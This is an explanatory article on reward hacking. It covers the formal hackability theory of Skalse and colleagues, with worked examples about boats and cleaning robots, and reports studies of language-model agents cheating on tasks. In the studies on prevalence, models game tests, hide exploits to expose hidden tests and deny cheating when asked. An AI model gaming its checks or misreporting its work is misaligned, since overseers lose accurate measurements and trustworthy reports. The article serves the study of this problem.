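# Reward hacking: its formal definitions and its kinds

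## Rewards, proxies and the behaviour called reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI system scores highly on the reward its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. "Specification gaming" means much the same thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of about sixty examples and compares the behaviour to that of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers without learning the material.

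The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), written by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people who play the game take its goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

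This example involves two reward functions. The *true reward* would score behaviour exactly as the designer intends, which here means rewarding a fast finish. Nobody had written it down, and designers usually can't. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on, here the game's score, standing in for the true reward. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games on the assumption that score would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI explains that people use imperfect but easily measured proxies because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do. These proxies often work well.

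### Policies, returns and the occupancy measure

Formal work on reward hacking compares how the same behaviour scores under two different rewards. The notation here follows *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment then moves it to a next state, possibly at random. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

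Later rewards usually count for less. A reward at step $t$, counting from 0, has the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The *return* of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with the same discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers visit counts and write them $F^\pi(s,a)$. Return is then reward times occupancy, summed over all states and actions:

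$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

The formula only regroups a sum. Adding up an agent's rewards in the order they arrive gives the same total as counting how often each situation comes up, multiplying each count by its reward, and adding the results. The second method is useful because the counts depend only on the policy and the environment, so they stay the same when one reward function is replaced with another.

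A toy version of the boat race has two states, the track and the lagoon. The boat starts on the track, where at each step it can stay or move to the lagoon. Once in the lagoon, it stays there. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. Suppose the proxy reward is 2 per step on the track and 3 per step in the lagoon, while the true reward is 1 per step on the track and 0 in the lagoon. Both rewards depend only on the state, so we can count states and ignore actions.

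A boat that always stays on the track has a track count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A boat that leaves at the first opportunity spends step 0 on the track and every later step in the lagoon, so its track count is 1 and its lagoon count is 9. A random policy that leaves with probability 1/9 at each step has a track count of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5, because the chance of still being on the track is multiplied by 8/9 at each step and the discount by 0.9. Its lagoon count is also 5.

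| Policy | Track count | Lagoon count | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay on the track | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Leave with probability 1/9 at each step | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Leave at once | 1 | 9 | 29 | 1 |

Training that raises the proxy return moves the boat's policy down the table, and the true return falls with each row. Each unit of occupancy that shifts from track to lagoon adds 1 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return. The random policy's counts are five-ninths of the way between those of the other two policies, so both of its returns are too. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the central result of Skalse and colleagues depends on this linearity.

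The counts in each row add up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers divide by this total so that the occupancy measure sums to 1. This rescaling doesn't change how policies are ranked.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

Unlike CoastRunners, a request to summarise a letter or fix a program doesn't come with a score, so developers who want to train a language model by reinforcement learning have to build one. They have three main ways of doing so. In the first, people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model trains on the predictions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a general form of this scheme, on the assumption that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. The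 reward model also saves labour, since reinforcement learning needs far more scored attempts than people could rate by hand. In the second, another language model replaces the human rater as judge and grades answers against written instructions. The third is an automatic check. For code this is typically a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and compare its output with the expected output.

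The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model, a judge or a test program, and each kind of evaluator yields a proxy. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives two examples of proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Rogero also describes a case from 2026 in which a learned reward went slightly wrong. Several versions of ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" persona, which happened to score outputs that mentioned such creatures above similar outputs that didn't. Models trained on that reward learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which strengthened the habit.

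### Four kinds of case

The cases that researchers call reward hacking differ in where the fault lies. Krakovna and colleagues supply an example of each of four kinds:

- *Misspecified objective.* A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it simply flipped the red block over.
- *Simulator bug.* A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
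- *Fooled evaluator.* A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded.
- *Tampered channel.* A very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward signal to a high value; this example is hypothetical.

Real cases can be hard to sort into these kinds, and sources classify the boat differently. OpenAI presents it as a misspecified reward. Krakovna and colleagues agree, but attribute it more narrowly to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards along the way to the final goal. Leike and colleagues cite it as an instance of exploiting a bug in the simulator. OpenAI's reading seems better, since nothing in its account suggests that the game malfunctioned. The targets reappeared, the boat hit them, and the score went up as the rules provided.

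### Why a definition is hard to give

An informal definition such as the one at the head of this section depends on the phrase "what they wanted", which is hard to apply when a system does something its designers never thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised human experts with its 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The flipped Lego block was also a surprise, and it also did very well on the objective the system was given. The informal definition doesn't make clear why the move counts as brilliant and the flipped block as a hack.

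Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the specification. AlphaGo's objective was to win, which was what its designers wanted, so an unusual way of winning was welcome. The Lego objective left out most of the conditions for a stack. A corrected version would have to require at least that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. But they also place the two cases on a single spectrum from less to more correct specifications, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

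Without the last column of the table for the toy boat race, leaving at once is the best of the three policies. Only the true return, shown in that column, marks it as a hack, and designers don't have the true return. They have only their reaction to the behaviour, which depends on what they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to compare training algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent wins its points through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the stated objective. By that standard the boat in the lagoon was a success, though it was a failure for someone who wanted a boat that races. The behaviour alone therefore does not settle whether it is a hack. A definition has to name a true reward, or something that serves the same purpose, and assume it is available for comparison, even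 though in practice it rarely is.

Once the true reward is named, it is still hard to say what makes the other reward a *proxy* for it. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable when they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. This test correctly counts the boat's score and the true reward as hackable. But suppose an engineer loads the wrong file, and the boat trains on a reward written for another game, which gives 1 for each step in the lagoon and 0 on the track. Staying on the track now returns 0 and leaving at once returns 9, the reverse of the true order, so this pair is hackable too. Yet it would be odd to say that the boat hacked its reward, because it did what the file rewarded and the file had nothing to do with racing.

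The definition cannot capture this because it treats the two reward functions symmetrically and doesn't mark either as a proxy for the other. It also makes a constant reward unhackable with respect to any true reward, even though such a reward is useless for training. For example, a reward of 1 for every step, wherever the boat is, gives every policy a return of 10, so it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points, calling the symmetry counter-intuitive and setting constant rewards aside as uninteresting. The game's score differs from the wrong file because OpenAI had some reason to trust the score, since someone who races well in the normal way hits targets as they go. A definition that reflects this difference has to specify a range of ordinary behaviour over which the proxy and true reward are correlated, and then say how that correlation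 fails outside it.

### How common it is in 2026

Recent studies mostly measure reward hacking in language models working as agents on tasks set in a prompt, whether or not training ever rewarded the particular cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a typical working definition: satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

In the newest comparison, the rate at which leading models cheat ranges from under 1 percent to more than half of runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Among models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A December news report on the same results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами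 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A low rate of reward hacking on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about other settings. Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder variants. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the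 first round, before any teammate had submitted work they could copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

Frequent cheating makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is roughly the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

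Studies conflict on whether more capable models reward hack more. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third that found the opposite. Comparisons between studies are uncertain because they depend on judgments about which runs were cheats. Efroni notes that human inspectors or language models usually make these judgments, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks beforehand, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

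## The strict definition of an unhackable proxy, and why none exists across all policies

To find out when it is safe to optimise a proxy, Skalse and colleagues first asked an easier question, which was when doing so could make behaviour worse. They assume only that training tends to move towards policies with higher proxy return, by whatever route and whether or not it ever finds the best policy. Training might therefore step from any policy to any other with a higher proxy return, so it could make behaviour worse if any such step lowers the true return.

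Their Definition 1 turns this check into a relation between two reward functions. The rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable*, relative to a policy set $\Pi$ and an environment, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Let $R_1$ be the proxy and $R_2$ the true reward. The rewards are *unhackable* if $\Pi$ contains no policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both inequalities are strict, so even with an unhackable proxy, a switch can lower the true return if it leaves the proxy return unchanged.

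Two rewards are *equivalent* on $\Pi$ if they put its policies in the same order, and a reward is *trivial* on $\Pi$ if it gives every policy the same return. A proxy that is trivial or equivalent to the true reward is unhackable, because it never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist. A designer would hope so, because a useful proxy is simpler than the true reward and still safe to train on.

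The relation is symmetric, because switching back from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ reverses both changes. It is not transitive. In the boat race, a constant reward is unhackable with respect to both the game's score and the true reward, but the score is hackable with respect to the true reward. A designer therefore can't show that a proxy is unhackable by comparing it with an intermediate reward and then comparing that reward with the true one.

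### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A reward function gives each room a value, listed in that order, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms cleaned. Under the reward [1, 2, 3], a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a return of 4.

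Suppose the rooms matter equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable. To raise its proxy return, the robot must clean more of the two listed rooms than before, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return can't fall, though it may not rise.

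If the owner asks only for the attic to be cleaned, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

The owner might instead include every room and value them all equally. Under this proxy, [1, 1, 1], the reward is the number of rooms cleaned. This is safe if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], because cleaning more rooms is then always better. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst two rooms 2.5, while the best two are worth 3.5 and all three 4.5. But if the kitchen is worth 3, so that the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, by 3 to 2.5. The proxy ranks these two options the other way round.

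Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is a borderline case, because the omitted kitchen is worth exactly as much as the attic. The proxy and the true reward are unhackable only because a tie doesn't count as a reversal. Skalse and colleagues found no simple general method for choosing safe omissions, so someone has to compare the sets of rooms with each other.

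### When the robot can act at random

So far the robot has made fixed choices, but policies in reinforcement learning usually assign probabilities to actions. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing. On average, it earns 0.5 on both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1]. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5, so allowing random choices makes the previously unhackable pair hackable.

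The proxy that counts rooms also fails, even with the true reward under which it was safe before: 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom one time in five, earns an average of 1.2 on the proxy and 1.3 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

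The proxy was safe with fixed choices because its returns came in whole steps, and nothing the owner had left out was worth more than a step. With random policies, the proxy return can rise by any amount, however small, so making the kitchen less important doesn't prevent hacking. If the kitchen is truly worth a small amount $k$, a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and $k$ on the true reward, while a robot that cleans the attic with probability $k/2$ earns $k/2$ on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy return from 0 to $k/2$ but lowers the true return from $k$ to $k/2$. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable for every $k$ above zero, although the loss shrinks with $k$.

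A proxy that rounds off the true reward can also be hacked. Skalse and colleagues describe an agent moving along a line, where the true reward is a smooth bell curve and the proxy is a step function. Suppose three neighbouring positions have true rewards of 1, 2 and 9 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Staying in the middle earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Moving left or right on a coin toss earns an average true reward of 5 but an average proxy reward of only 0.5, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

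### A proof for policies with memory

The same thing happens in every environment. The proof is shortest for policies that can depend on the history of the run, because such a policy can toss a coin at the start and act on the result until the end. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable on the set of all such policies and neither is trivial. We want to show that they are equivalent.

1. Among the policies with the highest $R_1$ return, take one with the highest $R_2$ return and call it $\pi^*$. No policy can beat it on $R_2$. A policy that did so could not have a lower $R_1$ return, since the rewards would then be hackable, and it could not have a higher one, since $\pi^*$ has the maximum. It would have to tie on $R_1$ and win on $R_2$, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is best under both rewards. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\bot$ is worst under both.

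2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\bot$ otherwise, deciding once at the start. Its return under each reward is a weighted average:
$$J_i(\pi_\lambda)=\lambda J_i(\pi^*)+(1-\lambda)J_i(\pi_\bot)$$
As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns climb steadily from their minimum to their maximum.

3. The mixtures therefore work as a ruler. For any policy $\pi$ there is exactly one $\alpha$ for which $\pi_\alpha$ has the same $R_1$ return as $\pi$, and exactly one $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ has the same $R_2$ return.

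4. Suppose $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, and let $\delta$ lie halfway between them. Then $\pi_\delta$ has a higher $R_1$ return than $\pi$, because $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha$, and a lower $R_2$ return, because $\delta$ is below $\beta$. That would make the rewards hackable. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$.

5. Every policy thus has a single position on the ruler, and both rewards order policies by that position. They are equivalent.

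The proof also shows how to find a reversal. For the robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning everything is the best policy under both rewards and cleaning nothing is the worst. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. On a scale from the worst policy (0) to the best (1), that puts it at 1/3 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The midpoint of these positions is 1/6, which corresponds to cleaning the whole house one time in six and otherwise doing nothing. This policy has a true return of 1/2 and a proxy return of 1/3, so it is better than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy but worse under the true reward.

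### Policies without memory

Most theory concerns *stationary* policies, which depend only on the current state and so can't depend on an earlier coin toss. Skalse and colleagues point out that averaging two policies' action probabilities is not a substitute for tossing a coin between them. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin between "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction and sticks to it. An agent that follows the averaged probabilities chooses again at every step, so it wanders back and forth.

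The proof still holds because, when the discount factor is below 1, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove this in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* by constructing the counterpart. In each state, it chooses actions with probabilities equal to the original policy's discounted action frequencies in that state.

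In the toy boat race, for example, suppose a boat tosses a weighted coin once, then stays on the track forever with probability 4/9 or leaves at once with probability 5/9. Its track count is (4/9 × 10) + (5/9 × 1) = 5. A memoryless boat that leaves with probability 1/9 at each step also has a track count of 5. The two boats behave differently, since the first leaves immediately or never, but they earn the same return under every reward function. Each mixture in the proof likewise has a memoryless policy that earns the same returns, so the conclusion holds for the set of all stationary policies.

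### The argument from linearity

Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to prove a stronger result, their Theorem 1. In any environment, if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on a policy set that contains an open set, they are equivalent on that policy set.

In an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a stationary policy is specified by $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A set of policies is open if, starting from any policy in it, one can change all of these numbers a little, in any combination, without leaving the set.

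The proof first moves from action probabilities to occupancy measures. Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, and so reaches every state. Dividing the count for an action in a state by the total count for that state recovers the action's probability, so no two of these policies share an occupancy measure. The map from policies to occupancy measures is also continuous, and the two spaces have the same dimension, so the map takes open sets to open sets by invariance of domain, a standard theorem in topology. Each of these occupancy measures is therefore the center of a small ball in which every point is the occupancy measure of some policy in the set.

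*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the occupancy measures of all stationary policies as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. This polytope is the smallest convex shape that contains the points for the deterministic policies. Return is linear on it, so the policies with any given return form a flat slice through it, and all the slices for one reward are parallel.

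Two slices pass through the policy at the centre of the small ball, one of equal $R_1$ return and one of equal $R_2$ return. If the slices differ, they cross and cut the ball into four wedges. In one wedge, the $R_1$ return is higher than at the centre and the $R_2$ return is lower. The ball has no gaps, so some policy lies in that wedge and the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same slice and increase towards the same side of it, since otherwise any step across it would raise one return and lower the other. Because each reward's slices are parallel, two rewards that order policies the same way inside the ball also do so across the whole solid.

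The robot gives a three-dimensional picture of this. When it acts at random, its return depends only on its probabilities of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. These probabilities fill a cube, whose corners are the eight fixed choices. At the centre of the cube, where each probability is 0.5, the proxy [1, 1, 0] returns 1 and the true reward returns 1.5. Raising the attic's probability to 0.55 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.4 changes these to 1.05 and 1.45. A change a thousand times smaller would also raise one and lower the other. At the corners there are no small changes to make, which is why the proxy was safe for fixed choices. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains another proof of the theorem, based on gradients.)

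### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

The policies that give every action a nonzero probability form an open set, so any unhackable, non-trivial pair of reward functions is equivalent on the set of all stationary policies (Corollary 1).

Requiring a proxy to be unhackable across all policies may be too strict. A competent training method won't settle on a policy that does badly on the proxy, so reversals among poor policies may not matter. Training may also produce policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, with a little randomness for exploration, and then reversals among very random policies may not matter. Skalse and colleagues consider both restrictions. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-suboptimal if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\delta$-deterministic if in every state it takes some action with probability at least $\delta$.

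Corollary 2 shows that neither restriction helps if $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta < 1$. Returns change continuously with the policy, so an optimal policy with a small enough amount of noise added in every state stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and so do all the policies close to it. Similarly, a deterministic policy with a little noise added still satisfies the $\delta$ restriction, and so do all the policies close to it. Both sets therefore contain an open set, so Theorem 1 applies.

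The reversals that remain needn't be small. Compare two robots under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1]:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and bedroom, never the kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms, but skip the attic one time in twenty | 1.95 | 2.95 |

Both policies are within 0.05 of the best possible proxy return, and both make the same choice at least 95 percent of the time. Yet switching from the thorough robot to the one that ignores the kitchen raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.95. The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set. Finite sets contain none, and for these Skalse and colleagues show that, degenerate cases aside, there are always unhackable pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent.

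### What survives

Skalse and colleagues overstate their result in the abstract, where they write that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. Their Theorem 1 also allows equivalent rewards. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe the unhackable proxies as those that equal the true reward up to scaling. This is also too narrow, because rewards that look very different can rank policies identically.

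Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second applies to rewards that depend on the next state, and shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The third is *potential-based shaping*, which allows much more freedom than the other two.

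The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds a term to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With discounting, each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ordering doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this shaping as a safe way to give an agent hints. They also proved that any other added reward for moving between states can lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

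In the toy boat race, the true reward is 1 per step on the track and 0 in the lagoon. If we give the lagoon a potential of 20 and the track a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1 for each step that stays on the track, 19 for the step that moves to the lagoon, and −2 for each step in the lagoon. A boat that leaves at once gets 19 and then a discounted total of −18 in the lagoon, for a return of 1. A boat that stays on the track has a return of 10. Both returns are the same as under the true reward.

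The targets in CoastRunners give points again on every lap, and the boat never loses those points, so this bonus doesn't come from a potential. Ng and his colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of this kind.

Designers can therefore add as many hints as they like, in the right form, but they can't leave out anything that affects the true return. An equivalent proxy has to distinguish between policies wherever the true reward does.

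### Testing the premises

Skalse and colleagues consider only environments with finitely many states and actions, and *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current situation and not on what came before. The result doesn't seem to depend on either restriction. The proof for policies with memory needs only that a best and a worst policy exist, and that choosing between two policies by coin toss gives the average of their returns. This averaging holds for any objective that is an expected total, even one that scores whole histories. It fails when designers care about the worst outcome instead of the average one, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

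The requirement that the policy set contain an open set is a more serious restriction. A neural network sets action probabilities in a vast number of states with far fewer parameters, so the policies it can produce form a thin surface in the space of all policies and contain no open set. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their account of infinite policy sets is incomplete. Even so, two rewards are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite order, and a flexible network can probably represent such a pair.

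Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy just as much as the opposite. Such a policy is usually harmless, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true return.

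The paper considers two obvious ways to make the definition one-sided. The first is to look only at sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises. This doesn't change the definition, because any reversed pair is such a sequence when the policy with the lower proxy return comes first. The second is to look only at policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and Corollary 2 rules that out.

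The definition also sets no minimum level of harm. For the robot with proxy [1, 1, 0], any true loss from a change of policy that raises the proxy return is smaller than the kitchen's value. The pair is hackable whether the kitchen is worth 0.01 or 1, though an owner would hardly notice a loss of less than 0.01. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than a set amount. Laidlaw and colleagues regard a threshold as essential to any good definition, and set theirs at the true return of a base policy, the ordinary behaviour from which optimisation starts.

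The largest gap is that the definition covers every step that raises the proxy return, however unlikely training is to take it. In the table above, the thorough robot does not have to give up the kitchen to raise its proxy return. Cleaning all three rooms every time also has a proxy return of 2, so training could just as easily improve the robot. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues support this. They optimised imperfect proxies in a range of small artificial environments, and as the optimisation grew stronger the true return eventually fell in 19.3 percent of cases. By Theorem 1, every non-trivial proxy that ordered policies differently from the true reward was hackable, so most hackable proxies caused no visible fall in the true return.

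Skalse and colleagues defend ignoring the path of training by arguing that nobody can predict it well. They cite work on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers have studied for years. Better tuning of the training method produced a new cartwheeling gait, which outperformed earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. If such jumps are possible, a guarantee that holds for every path is worth having, but the theorem shows that none is available for large policy sets.

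### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues apply their result to a disagreement about what reward functions are for. Some researchers use them to specify a task, and others hope to encode human values in them. Specifying a task is the more modest aim, but it can still produce a hackable proxy. For example, a reward might cover washing dishes and nothing else. The people who want clean dishes also care about the crockery, the water bill and the cat's safety, so the dishwashing reward is a proxy for a much broader true reward. The two rewards aren't equivalent, since the dishwashing reward gives the same return to washing up carefully and to washing up while flooding the kitchen. The dishwashing reward isn't trivial either, so the two are hackable by Corollary 1.

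Leaving something out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero, so any gain on the task, however slight, outranks any loss in what was left out, just as the robot's extra 0.05 in the attic outranked a loss of 1 in the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions must encode broad values or risk being hacked, and they suspect that encoding broad values may be intractable. They suggest looking at methods that rely less on maximising a reward, such as imitating human demonstrations or imposing separate constraints on behaviour. They consider learned reward models "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

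Skalse and colleagues rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The theorem proves that the dishwashing reward and human values disagree about some pair of policies, but not that a dishwashing robot will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference would matter much if it did. "Cannot be safely optimised" is therefore a stronger claim than the theorem supports. They also observed in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, a claim that is harder to make now that some leading models cheat in more than half of their runs on ordinary tasks. Still, because of the theorem, nobody can show that a narrow reward is safe under unlimited optimisation over all policies by arguing that it never ranks two of them the wrong way round. Any assurance has to come from limiting which policies the agent can adopt, or how hard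 it optimises.

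## Restricted settings in which unhackable proxies exist

The impossibility theorem requires a policy set that contains an open set, so that some policy in it can change slightly in any direction, which is impossible in a finite set. Finite sets arise when an agent acts deterministically in an environment with finitely many states and actions, or when a developer picks one model from a shortlist. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their Theorem 2, that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They assume only that at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures, and this assumption is slightly too weak.

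### Turning the reward until two policies tie

The proof starts from the true reward $R_1$ and changes it gradually into $-R_1$, which reverses the ranking of policies. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before they can switch order. At the first tie between policies that $R_1$ ranks strictly, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to $R_1$. It isn't equivalent to $R_1$, because it gives equal returns to two policies whose returns differ under $R_1$.

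The only risk is that all the policies tie at once, which would make the proxy trivial. Suppose an agent chooses one of three prizes, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Shrinking all the rewards together produces no new ties until all three are 0. Lowering only the third reward to 1 gives 0, 1 and 1, so the second and third prizes tie and the first is still worse. The agent can then raise the proxy's return only by switching away from the first prize, which also raises the true return.

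Skalse and colleagues picture the process as rotating the reward's contour lines in the space of occupancy measures, where each policy is a point. As the lines turn, one eventually passes through two points that used to lie on different lines.

### When the occupancy measures lie on one line

For some finite policy sets, every unhackable pair of rewards is equivalent or includes a trivial reward. The toy boat race gives an example with three policies: stay on the track, leave with probability 1/9 at each step, and leave at once. With a reward of $x$ per step on the track and $y$ per step in the lagoon, their returns are $10x$, $5x+5y$ and $x+9y$. The second return exceeds the first by $5(y-x)$, and the third exceeds the second by $4(y-x)$. The returns therefore increase from the first policy to the third if $y > x$, decrease if $y < x$, and are all equal if $y = x$. No choice of $x$ and $y$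 ties exactly two of the policies, which any other kind of unhackable pair would require.

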